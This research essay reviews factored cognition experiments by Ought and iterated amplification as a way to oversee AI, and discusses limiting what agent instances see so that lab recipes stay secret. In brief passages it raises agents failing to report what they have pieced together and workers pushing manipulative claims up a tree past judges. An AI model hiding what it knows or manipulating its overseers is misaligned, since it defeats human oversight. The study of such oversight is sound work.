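# Evidence from factored cognition experiments on how far research tasks decompose

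## Factored cognition and the question of context

Factored cognition is the attempt to do a complex thinking task by splitting it into small subtasks, each given to a worker with minimal context. The worker may be a person, a single call to a language model, or an agent, which is a model that works over many steps with tools such as a code editor. The planner splits the task, writes the subtasks and combines the results. Context is everything a worker sees about the task: its goal, background, current state and earlier results.

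Ought, a non-profit that tested factored cognition on people from 2018 to 2020, describes the aim on its project page, *Factored Cognition*, as solving difficult problems through "small and mostly context-free contributions", each made by a worker with no view of the whole. The people who design an electric car's battery and the people who design its steering also have separate jobs, but they all know they are building a car. Factored cognition requires self-contained subtasks, which a worker can do without knowing the larger task. For example, someone who has never seen a hard physics problem, and doesn't know that physics is involved, could still solve two of its equations for an unknown, but couldn't judge whether the approach so far looks promising.

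The same page describes a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but cannot learn enough of an unfamiliar branch of physics to answer a question about it. If that person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each and whose answers arrive instantly, this adds up to 25 hours of thinking. If each copy can call on 100 more, the second layer adds up to another 2,500 hours. But no one thinks for longer than 15 minutes, so anything a student would normally build up over weeks of reading has to pass between workers in writing.

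In a 2018 talk, also called *Factored Cognition*, Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller asked whether the method can match what a single person achieves by working over time, on essentially all important tasks, and if so, whether it can match or beat any other systematic approach given a large enough budget. He pointed out that a tree of question-answering workers can run any algorithm, since each worker need only carry out one step. So when decomposition fails on a problem, the failure is in the planning, because no combination of short tasks produced the right program. He thought the method would have particular trouble with problems that people solve using concepts they have learned slowly, such as an exercise from the middle of a maths textbook, which relies on unwritten habits of thought that the reader formed by doing the earlier exercises.

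### Where the idea came from

Factored cognition grew out of iterated amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for getting many copies of a weak but trusted reasoner to do the work of a stronger one. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) gives the example of a weak question-answerer that cannot answer whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. It can answer how solubility is measured, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). A person who asks those three questions can work out that sugar is about six times more soluble. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training procedure. A human expert breaks a question into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then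 learns to produce the combined answer directly, the expert coordinates copies of the improved model, and the cycle repeats. The purpose was oversight. No person can directly judge a model's work on a task like designing a transit system, and the model may learn to game a rough substitute such as user satisfaction, but a person can still judge the small pieces. Narrow subtasks were useful because they put the reasoning in writing, where people could inspect it and a model could learn to imitate it, and were not meant to keep information from the workers.

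That purpose requires little efficiency. Christiano and colleagues need the copies only to do better together than one does alone. If ten copies do 10 per cent better than one, the model has something to learn from, and the tree of subtasks is no longer needed once training is over. A laboratory that ran its research through such a tree would have to pay for every subtask each time, so decomposition could succeed by Christiano's standard and still be far too expensive to use.

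Christiano and colleagues assumed that hard tasks can be decomposed. They trained models on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm did all the splitting. They acknowledged that this did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) doubted that they can. He imagined workers who live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, unless they were blindly operating a machine that none of them understood. Christiano had already considered a similar puzzle, in which one-day workers who have never met calculus must write a good textbook on general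 relativity, and had called it a hard problem. His answer to Yudkowsky was to run the experiment on simpler tasks about which the two had different intuitions.

Both puzzles depend on what a worker can learn in a day. A present-day language model can already do calculus but lacks information about the particular task. "Little context" can therefore mean quite different things, such as little background knowledge or little information about the task.

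### Four kinds of context

Suppose a few colleagues are organising a retirement dinner for about forty guests, and one of them has the job of ordering dessert.

The overall goal in this example is to hold a retirement dinner. Someone who knows this might order one big cake with a name on it, while someone who does not will probably order forty individual desserts. Background knowledge is whatever holds regardless of how the preparations are going, such as which bakers deliver on Sundays, that two of the guests cannot eat nuts, and that cream does badly in a warm hall. The current state of the work is how far the preparations have got, for instance that the order form is half full and 200 euros remain in the budget. The results of other pieces include one colleague's count of 38 replies and another's choice of a heavy main course, which is a reason to order a light dessert.

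A planner who knows all this can write: "Order 38 nut-free lemon tarts for at most 200 euros, for delivery to the hall at five on Sunday." That subtask is self-contained. The worker doesn't need to know about the occasion, the replies or the main course, because the planner has already read it all and reduced it to one instruction. Someone still needs the full context to write that instruction, and here it is the planner.

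Christiano and colleagues hoped that even the planner could work with less context. Their example is a question about the risks in a hundred-page design document. Answering it requires understanding the entire document, but splitting it up may not. The planner would look at small parts as needed, and the pieces would depend on less and less of the text until each concerned an isolated fact. But some pieces depend on the answers to others. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) splits the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those two kinds of attack might interact. Different people can work on the first two independently, but whoever works on the interaction needs to know what the others found.

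### Three ways to limit a worker

Experimenters have restricted context by limiting how long a worker has, how many characters they read and write, or how much of the tree of subtasks they can see. Results under one limit do not carry over directly to another.

A time limit lets workers look at any of the available material until their time runs out. Workers usually had 90 seconds in Ought's early question-answering sessions, and they had ten minutes in its programming relays. How much they can take in depends on how fast they read, so a language model could read several books in the same ten minutes that leave a person struggling. A character limit is stricter in this respect because it caps the text itself. Ought came to favour character limits, giving 400 characters of input and output, or about 70 words, as an example.

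A worker with a limited view of the tree sees one question, their own notes, and the answers to any subquestions they ask, but not the questions above or beside theirs. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates this with a multiplication problem. A worker who has to find 351 × 5,019 asks others for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then asks for the sum of those two answers and one more 5,019, and reports 1,761,669. The person who works out 50 × 5,019 wouldn't know what the product was for, even with unlimited time and paper. In a chain, every worker receives the original problem along with the notes of earlier workers, so they can all see the goal, and only limited time keeps them from taking in the rest.

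The taxonomy also describes pointers, which are labels that stand in for data. A worker who sees "What is #1 times #2?" can pass both labels to other workers without opening either. Pointers also let a worker with a very small window read a whole book one passage at a time, so a low character limit does not guarantee that the worker can access only a little material.

When workers each see only a small part of a task, each may act sensibly on what they see while the overall result is wrong, and nobody notices because nobody sees the whole. Ought proposes a command that gives a worker a pointer to the entire tree so that they can inspect it. This is a natural fix for oversight, but an awkward one for anyone who limited what workers see precisely so that none of them could see everything.

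### Recipes and exposure

An AI laboratory might limit how much each researcher knows in order to protect the techniques behind its models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that these techniques could let others train powerful systems with fewer resources. Security for such secrets is probably more neglected than security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Know-how is scattered through code, documents and conversations, while weights can be kept in one place and guarded. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* makes compartmentalization the central principle for protecting know-how, with isolated systems and significant restrictions on ordinary research practice at the higher security levels. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives an example in which one team writes the filter that removes spam from the training data and another writes the filter for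 hidden messages, so that no insider understands the complete pipeline. The paper acknowledges that this approach has downsides.

These proposals mainly concern human staff, but the same reasoning applies if agents do the research. An agent instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. Its logs might leak, or it might pass on what it knows while doing another job. A laboratory may therefore want to prevent any single instance from seeing a complete recipe.

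A recipe here is the set of choices someone would need to know to reproduce a research result. For a new training method, it might include the mix of data, the objective, the order of the training stages and a few settings that took months to find. (Ought's later *Factored Cognition* primer uses the word for a program that describes how to break down a task.) Exposure is how much a worker can learn or infer about the recipe from what the planner shows it and from what it observes while working, such as file names, error messages or test results.

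How much context a task requires is different from how much it reveals. In the retirement dinner example, a baker who gets an order for "one cake for forty, iced with *Happy retirement, Maria*" needs no further context, but learns the occasion, the guest of honour and the size of the party. The colleague who draws up the seating plan needs pages of background on who is not speaking to whom, but learns nothing about the menu, so if the menu is the secret, the planner can safely share all of that background. Similarly, in research, an instruction to implement an unusual training objective may need no further explanation and still reveal the most valuable part of the training method, whereas fixing a fault in a public software library may take a hundred pages of documentation that anyone can download. An experiment in which workers do well with very little context is therefore evidence about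 how much context they need, but does not measure how much they could have inferred from it.

Exposure also accumulates. A worker who is asked how much salt dissolves in a litre of water cannot tell that the question is part of a comparison, but if the same worker is asked about sugar a minute later, the comparison is obvious. A planner who only wants correct answers can ignore this, but one who cares about exposure has to keep track of what each worker has already seen.

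The planner is the hardest worker to keep from seeing the whole project. Whoever ordered the 38 lemon tarts knew everything about the dinner, and a laboratory that hides its recipe from every other worker may still have one instance with access to all of it. Splitting up the planning would help. In the kind of tree Ought described, each worker plans only the level directly below, so nobody needs the full plan, although the worker at the top still knows the original question and sees the final answer.

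## Question trees and ten-minute relays: the first experiments with people, 2018

Ought began two projects with groups of people in the autumn of 2018. In the first, participants answered reading questions through trees of subquestions, using Mosaic, a web app Ought had built for splitting up questions and passing pointers between them. In the second, Relay, programmers worked in a chain, each spending ten minutes on a puzzle before handing it to the next person. Ought described both projects as exploratory. It wanted to learn how to run such experiments and to reach the point where a group could reliably solve simple problems in pieces, and it did not expect substantial evidence for or against factored cognition for some months.

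### Reading questions in Mosaic

Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions over about two months. Each had 7 to 10 participants, who came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety) and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including some time discussing strategy. In all but one session, they worked on questions about short passages from the reading section of the SAT, the American college admissions test.

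A participant saw one workspace at a time, containing a single question, and usually had 90 seconds to work on it. They could answer the question or write subquestions for others, giving each subquestion part of their time budget. The software then gave them another workspace. Ought had first expected a human manager to assign the work, but this was harder than it looked, because the manager had to keep two people from opening the same workspace, divide the effort evenly between questions, and make sure subquestions were finished before anyone returned to the original question. Multi-user sessions became practical once a program did this.

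Reading is hard to split. Suppose the question is why the narrator of a story comes to distrust her uncle. Someone who reads the whole story will probably notice when this happens. In a tree, one worker has to ask others to find the places where the uncle appears and describe what he does, then compare reports from people who have each read one paragraph. If the distrust shows only as a change of tone between two paragraphs, there may be no worker who has read both.

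According to Ought, questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic. That is about 12 times as long, if the questions that were quickest for one person were also quickest for the group. Otherwise, the ratio could range from at least 6, for a ten-minute question that took an hour, to at least 24, for a five-minute question that took two hours.

These hours are probably the participants' combined time. In the second session, for example, the group worked on five questions. Seven to ten people working for an hour have 84 to 120 minutes of combined time for each of five questions, minus whatever they spend on discussion. Participants in the one-hour sessions solved only a few of the questions they attempted, which is about what we would expect if a question needs one to two hours of combined work. If the figure instead refers to hours on the clock, with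 several people working at once, the combined time was several times higher.

Splitting a task took far less effort when someone already had a complete procedure for it. During the same period, Derek Elkins at Ought used a related program, Affable, to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. He worked through two small expressions by asking and answering questions, and the software could then repeat his steps on any other expression without further help. Each step followed a rule that depended only on the current expression. No comparable rule exists for working out why a narrator distrusts her uncle, so the participants in Mosaic had to plan each question as they went.

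### Character limits and oracles

The 90-second limit forced people to split the questions, but it also made them frantic, and Ought suspected that this made the problems needlessly hard. It therefore came to prefer limits of about 400 characters, and it dropped the time limit in the last of the seven sessions. A time limit restricts both how much a worker can learn about the task and how long they can think about it, so when a worker fails, it is hard to tell which restriction was responsible. A character limit is a better test of how much context people need, because someone who sees only 70 words but has no deadline can still think carefully about them.

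Ought dealt with the overhead by adding oracles. An oracle is a participant with full background information and an unlimited budget who directly answers the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. For example, if everyone can see how to break down the question of what an unusual word in the passage means, an oracle can answer it, and the ordinary participants can spend their hour on less obvious decompositions.

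Oracles make the results harder to interpret. A correct answer at the top of a tree with oracles shows only that workers with little context could do the parts left to them. To conclude that they could have produced the answer by themselves, we have to trust the experimenters' judgment that the skipped parts were easy to split. Oracles would also be a poor shortcut for a laboratory that wants to hide a recipe, because using them means giving some people the full background.

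Other difficulties had more to do with teamwork than with context. Ought found that it wanted mostly the same people in every session so they could get better at decomposing questions. Participants also needed shared norms, for example on whether to use up a time budget or hand back time they couldn't use well. They proposed such norms but did not consistently follow them.

Ought hesitated to draw conclusions about feasibility, but said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It also thought that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. Even success on a passage that one person can read in a few minutes would be weak evidence about projects that take one person months.

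### Programming in ten-minute turns

The idea for Relay came from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had been reading Christiano's posts on amplification and thought they could be turned into a game. His example was the puzzle of finding the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. He didn't know how to solve it and didn't expect to get far in ten minutes, but he was 75 per cent confident he could solve it in five hours.

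In Shlegeris's version, the first player receives the puzzle by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. The first player might think of three approaches and leave instructions for others to investigate each one and write a summary. A later player would read the summaries and pursue the most promising approach. If that failed, someone would return to the summaries and choose again. Most players would have a small job, though whoever chose between the approaches would need to understand all three.

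Shlegeris expected the slowdown from splitting a task to depend on the length of the turns and the kind of work. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns much easier. He thought that he and other programmers with a similar style could build the visible part of an app in ten-minute turns with less than a twofold slowdown, because the next step is usually obvious.

Ben Goldhaber built the software for Relay and ran the games from September to November. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received only the puzzle, and each later player also got a shared document of notes and the code so far. The chain ended when someone found an answer that the website accepted.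 The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle.

Ought first reported that 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, or about 47 hours of work. The organisers later put the totals at 103 players and 48 hours, again for 40 problems. The players solved four of the problems.

Most of the 40 puzzles got little time, so solving only four of them was not clearly a failure. The 281 turns average out to seven per puzzle, or 70 minutes, which is within the range that one person would have needed. The longest chain took 41 turns, so the other 39 puzzles averaged about an hour each. Only 25 puzzles got at least five turns, so the other 15 got 40 minutes or less.

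Relay would therefore have needed almost no overhead to solve many of these puzzles in the time it had. Even at a sixfold overhead, the lowest estimated for Mosaic, a puzzle that takes one person 20 minutes would need 12 turns, and one that takes 90 minutes would need 54, more than any chain had. Most of the 47 hours went into the 36 puzzles that nobody finished, so dividing the total by the four solutions, which gives nearly 12 hours each, would overstate how long each solution took.

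The players had little chance to improve. They took fewer than three turns each on average, and a smaller group took many of the turns, so a typical player probably took even fewer. Ought found that people needed several attempts to learn the game, because doing well meant leaving the next person in a better position rather than rushing to the answer. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so a failed chain might reflect a lack of mathematical skill rather than a problem with splitting the task.

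The organisers concluded only that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working normally. They said "probably" because they had not made a rigorous comparison, and they left open whether practice would make players better at decomposing problems and coordinating.

### Where the turns went

Four of the chains show how differently the work could go.

| Puzzle | Turns | Time at ten minutes a turn | Result |
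|---|---:|---:|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved, with players quickly building on earlier work |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 70 minutes | Unsolved, but with significant progress on the mathematics |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Unsolved, with an answer that was off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved, with a one-line bug that lasted to the end |

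In the longest chain, the players had to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program tracked which digits a number had used so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The players made substantial progress on the rest of the problem, but none of them fixed that line, which is probably why they didn't solve it.

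All 41 players could look at the faulty line. But to recognise the mistake, a player had to read the problem, work out what the record was for and follow the code, which left very little of the ten minutes for questioning earlier players' work. A person working alone for an afternoon could have tried the program on small cases and traced a wrong count back to its source. Ought also noted that when the other players are strangers, it is hard to be confident that none of them introduced a bug earlier.

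Reading or tidying the notes could also use up a turn. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, this participant spent the full ten minutes reading the problem and the earlier attempts, and had no time even to restate the problem for the next player. On another puzzle, about prime numbers in a geometric sequence, the document became so messy that several players spent their turns tidying it and writing down what to do next. Players also began to cross out old notes and label others in brackets, so that the next player could tell what to skip.

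The same participant made the most progress when the notes contained a specific task. For one of the puzzles about primes, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. This is a self-contained subtask, because a programmer can write such a test in ten minutes without understanding the puzzle. In this participant's experience, by contrast, finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code.

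The request for a primality test could also have safely gone to an outsider, since so many programs need one that asking for it reveals little about the puzzle. Relay did not check this, because the player who wrote the primality test could have read the whole document, though they did not need to.

Relay's players had more context than they could absorb, and they did best when an earlier player had picked out the relevant part. Agent systems that pass notes between models also rely on this kind of curated context, which is the part of a task's history that a planner selects and passes to a worker. Relay had no separate planner, so players had to select the context during their own ten minutes.

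Ought listed a few strategies that seemed helpful. Players could spend part of their turn simplifying the information for the next person, write tests to check whether a subproblem was solved correctly, and keep a list of which tasks were ready to do and which were still too vague. Tests would have been especially useful in the 41-player chain, because a player can run a test without understanding the code it checks, although someone has to understand enough to write the test. Goldhaber later added that a planner should decide what a subtask has to return before working out how to do it. Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were most promising.

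### Do people split problems badly?

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth cited Relay in an argument that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work, which he thought was obvious to anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people. He argued that good ways of dividing a problem are scarce, and that people usually struggle to find one if they don't already have it. He called the piece an uncharitable rant and said it conveyed his intuitions rather than his considered opinion.

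Wentworth doubted that a group could succeed if every member did only a small, simple task. He did not deny that a hundred people can do more in a month than one, or that some work splits well, as on an assembly line. But he pointed out that a large project may contain many subproblems, and the whole project fails if even one of them can't be split without missing something crucial.

One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer has only a rough idea of what the business needs. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better contract than the two of them together. Similarly, he had seen product designers who could program do better than a designer and an engineer who had to explain things to each other.

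Wentworth heard about Relay from a participant, who said that players had about five minutes each (Wentworth was unsure of the number), mostly repeated each other's work and got little from the shared document. Eventually one player, usually the same person each time, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth said this basically matched the organisers' published account.

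Wentworth's recollection matches the organisers' account in part. They also described messy notes and players who struggled to find their bearings. But the turns lasted ten minutes, and players solved only four of the 40 puzzles, so in most chains no one solved the puzzle. The organisers did not mention a lone solver, and they described the players who solved Prize Strings as building on each other's work. Wentworth also recalled hearing about an upcoming Ought experiment in the summer of 2019, more than half a year after Relay ended, so he may have combined Relay with a later project.

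If one person did solve some of the puzzles in a single turn, this would further weaken the case for factored cognition, because the group would get credit for a solution that didn't come from splitting up the work. Relay's rules allowed this, but a worker at the bottom of a Mosaic tree could not have taken over without knowing the main question.

### The replies to Wentworth

The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that companies might be a poor guide, because amplification would use copies of one person or model. Unlike colleagues, the copies would share the same goals. They could also be nearly free, whereas a company has to pay for any extra people it hires to help with coordination. Economists' explanations of why organisations are inefficient depend heavily on people wanting different things, and Wei Dai asked why the same problems should remain among copies that want the same things.

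Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who largely shared a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. Even well-meaning people don't know how valuable a piece of work is to someone else or how much effort it takes them. He also worried that in a very large tree, persuasive claims would spread furthest. A worker far down might ignore the question and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and if the argument is compelling enough, each worker above will pass it on.

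Wei Dai agreed that finding out such things takes work but thought this mattered less when labour was almost free. He was also sceptical of Christiano's scheme and objected mainly to how confident Wentworth was.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, predicted poor results before anyone played Relay. He guessed that Shlegeris's puzzle about cubes would take a group more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. If he needed five hours, the group would need more than 250, or over 1,500 players working ten minutes each. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute puzzle, but thought the fifth player might ignore the earlier notes, work out the answer and leave instructions for others to turn it into code. Wentworth's source described something close to this four years later.

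Shah had expected the games to go badly, so the result gave him no reason to change his mind. He still thought that a team of copies of himself could do much better than he could alone if they had time to get used to a way of working together and improve it. Designers could develop such a method once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this and said that if proposals were going to depend on it, testing it with people should be a high priority.

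Relay could not distinguish between Wentworth's view and Shah's, because both predict that a group made up mostly of strangers with a few turns each will do badly. A persistent team that practised the same kind of problem for weeks, with enough turns per puzzle to make up for the overhead, would have been a better test. Ought had started running Relay with small teams by the end of 2018, but the organisers later set the project aside, and in 2019 the work with Mosaic moved towards checking answers that someone else had produced.

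### Engineers who need to know each other's work

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a problem that would remain even if every worker were skilled and cooperative. He agreed that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them alone. But on the teams he had worked in, everyone had to keep explaining things to each other until they understood much of the same material. He attributed this to leaky abstractions. An abstraction is a simplified description that lets someone use a part without knowing how it works inside, and it leaks when the hidden details turn out to matter.

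At his previous job, Byrnes often sketched algorithms, read the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users really needed, though he was not the best person on the team at each of these. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with the laser was to change the algorithm, which an engineer who knew only about the laser would have missed. Sometimes a problem with the chip went away once someone realised that the users' requirements were different from what the team had thought. He therefore thought that replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would make the project collapse, because nobody would understand their own task well enough to do it.

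A related objection is that a worker in a factored system is like someone who presents a report at a meeting and leaves. If a colleague then proposes something that person tried last week without success, nobody in the room knows it failed. A planner can pass on only the answers to questions it thought to ask, so it would have to know in advance that last week's failure would matter.

Byrnes said much the same about research. In his work on AI alignment he sometimes comes across small, self-contained tasks he could delegate, but he would have no idea how to decompose most of what he does. He gave an example that seems hard to split: Claude Shannon's invention in 1948 of information entropy, a measure of information nobody had thought of before.

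All of this is one researcher's experience rather than an experiment, and it concerns invention, where people are still discovering what the parts are and how they affect each other. A team building the tenth version of a familiar device may need far less shared understanding. But a laboratory's most valuable research is likely to be more like invention. If an agent has to find out why a training run keeps failing, and the cause is in data it isn't allowed to see, it may spend weeks adjusting the training code. The planner can avoid this by showing the agent the data, but that reveals another part of the recipe.

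## From producing answers to checking them, 2019 to 2020

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation, in which people split up the work of producing an answer, to factored evaluation, in which they split up the work of checking answers. If the question asks for all the nouns in a sentence, generation means listing them, and evaluation means deciding whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

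One reason for the switch was the size of the trees. In Mosaic, a group had already taken many times as long as one person to answer short reading questions, and Ought concluded that any interestingly complex task would need an extremely large tree. Oracles, who were fully informed experts, could answer whole branches, but someone had to choose which branches to leave to the participants. An obvious candidate was an adversary who wins by finding a place where decomposition fails. An experiment with oracles and an adversary is already close to factored evaluation.

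Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a finished Sudoku. If a person or a model can already write a good answer, nobody needs to rebuild it from small pieces. Ought was also thinking about how to train models. A model can imitate examples of good work, but it can't learn from them how bad a particular departure is. A judge who picks the better of two answers provides that signal.

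The switch to checking answers changed who had to work with limited context. In Mosaic, everyone except the oracles saw only a fragment of the task. In the new experiments, the experts read the whole text and only the judges were limited to fragments. The results are therefore about how little context a person needs to check an answer, not how little they need to produce one.

### A judge who can read 650 characters

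The new experiments were a game in which a judge faced a question such as what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or a little over 100 words, and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who could read all of it each gave an answer. One was honest, and the other was malicious and tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. Both could quote the review, but neither could lie about a quote's wording or position.

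The judge could ask the experts up to six questions before choosing, and each question started a new game. Both experts answered the question, and a different judge, who could also read only 650 characters, had to decide which answer was honest, asking further questions if necessary. A branch ended when a judge could choose without asking anything.

In a 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller worked through the example of Britain's plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The judge, who has not read the Wikipedia article about the plan, has to decide whether it could have worked. One expert answers that the approach had fundamental problems, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The judge asks for the best argument for one answer and then how strong that argument is. This leads to the television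 programme *MythBusters*, whose presenters built a small boat out of pykrete. Further down, a judge has to decide whether the presenters doubted that the material would work at full scale. One expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other quotes a passage in which the presenters doubt that anyone could build an aircraft carrier from it. Even a judge who knows nothing about the war can easily choose between these answers.

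That last question is a self-contained subtask, but the judges could not have thought of it alone, because they didn't know the article mentioned a television programme until an expert brought it up. In 2019 the game also relied on the honest experts to do their best out of goodwill, though Ought planned to eventually reward them for winning.

By October 2019, more than 60 people were working a combined 150-plus hours a week on the experiments, three times the total for all seven Mosaic sessions. Ought still could not show that judges reliably picked the honest answer, and the trees had become too large again. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments across 42 subquestions, and after more than two months they still had no answer to the original question. If every judge asks six questions, a tree reaches 42 subquestions in two levels and 258 in three.

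Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to explore only one path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This makes the game short enough to finish, but it works only if the honest expert knows which branch contains the mistake.

Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but most of the participants' strategies suited only the rules of this game and Pitchfork reviews. The more general ideas included asking the experts for a procedure for choosing between their answers, and asking each expert for a complete argument at the start so that judges could check it piece by piece, but none was sufficient on its own. Ought decided that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on strategies. It also decided that it should give each subtask to several people and combine their answers, because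 even skilled participants sometimes misread a question.

### One step of an argument at a time

In January 2020 William Saunders and others at Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, a report on an experiment with simpler, fixed arguments. An expert read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure whether the claim was true or false, and Ought treated this verdict as the correct answer. The expert then wrote an argument for the claim, even if it was false. Another expert who had read the review chose quotes to rebut the argument.

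Ought prepared each argument at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttal. At depth 2, several subclaims supported the main claim, each with its own quotes and rebuttals. Each judge saw just one step, either judging how likely a subclaim was to be true given the quotes or how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true.

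Ought used a weakest-link rule, counting a claim as true only if every step in its tree passed. At least four people judged each step, and Ought compared a chosen percentile of their estimates with a threshold. For example, if four judges give 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, so the step fails at a threshold of 50 per cent.

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps in total, or about four each. In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims that they classified correctly.

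| Depth | Percentile used | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (claim only) | 72 | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 (claim and quotes) | 30 | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 (claim, subclaims and quotes) | 1 | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the judgments, looking for the highest recall with precision above 80 per cent. The depth-0 results give an idea of how much this helped, because those judges saw no evidence. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to guess, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. With the best settings they still reached an accuracy of 0.55, while rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. Results at the other depths were better than at depth 0, but by less than a comparison with a coin toss would suggest.

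Results at depths 1 and 2 were similar. The judges accepted nine true claims and two false ones at depth 1, and ten true claims and one false one at depth 2. Ought did not consider this evidence of a real difference, and some depth-2 judges had also seen more text.

The results depend heavily on the settings. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments on average, so the 1st percentile was close to the lowest estimate, and a single very sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. This setting rejected nearly all the false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy was 0.55, the same as for judges who had seen no evidence.

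The judges detected some bad arguments. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates, nine of the trees for false claims contained a step below 25 per cent, compared with one of the trees for true claims. But their estimates for the same step varied widely, and they tended to believe what they read, so the average estimate was above 50 per cent for most of the false claims. The claims were also not a fair sample, because they were written by Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree.

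Ought also had trouble keeping the judges' context small. Because there were too few participants, many of them judged several steps of the same tree and could begin to piece the argument together. Ought tried to avoid this through scheduling, and discarded judgments from people who said they had seen too much. This was reasonable with cooperative participants and trees of about four steps, but an agent may not notice or report what it has pieced together.

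### When the evidence is all over the text

Ought examined the mistakes using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. Nine false claims passed at this setting. In eight of these, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing, and in eight, a single step was too complex. Many trees had both problems.

Many of the claims had the same structure. Call the false claim S, a short quote from the review q, and the full text of the review t. The quote makes the claim look likely, but the full text makes it very unlikely:

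P(S | q) > 0.6, while P(S | q, t) < 0.1

One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats". Someone who reads only these quotes will probably picture teenagers. The reviewer was complaining about immature adults in their twenties, as various remarks in the review make clear, including a mention that one of them is a college graduate. But the rebuttal could quote only 200 characters, and no passage that short showed the claim was false. About 300 characters would have been enough in some cases, but in others the correcting evidence was spread throughout the review, which might be 5,000 characters long.

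A calculation with made-up numbers shows why a slightly longer rebuttal may not help. Suppose a judge gives the claim a 60 per cent probability, and reading the rest of the review would lower that to 10 per cent. The odds in favour of the claim would fall from 3 to 2 to 1 to 9, a factor of 13.5. If ten independent, equally strong remarks scattered through the review produce this shift, each has to be only 1.3 times as likely to appear in a review about adults as in one about teenagers. A rebuttal with room for two of them lowers the judge's estimate to about 47 per cent, which leaves the judge undecided, while someone who has read all ten is 90 per cent sure that the claim is false.

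The judge also can't tell that anything is missing, and so has no reason to ask for more information. "Kids" and "brats" are ordinary words, and nothing in the quotes suggests that the rest of the review changes their meaning.

Ought suggested letting the second expert write rebuttals as well as quote them. A rebuttal such as "The activists are adults" gives the judge the key fact in 24 characters. But someone has to read the whole review to write it, and the judge has to trust that person or open another branch to check.

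Workers might also be able to split up the reading. Twenty-five of them could each take 200 characters of the review and report anything that bears on the activists' age, and one would find the college graduate. But all 25 would need to know that the question is about age, because a worker asked only to summarise the passage might leave out the degree.

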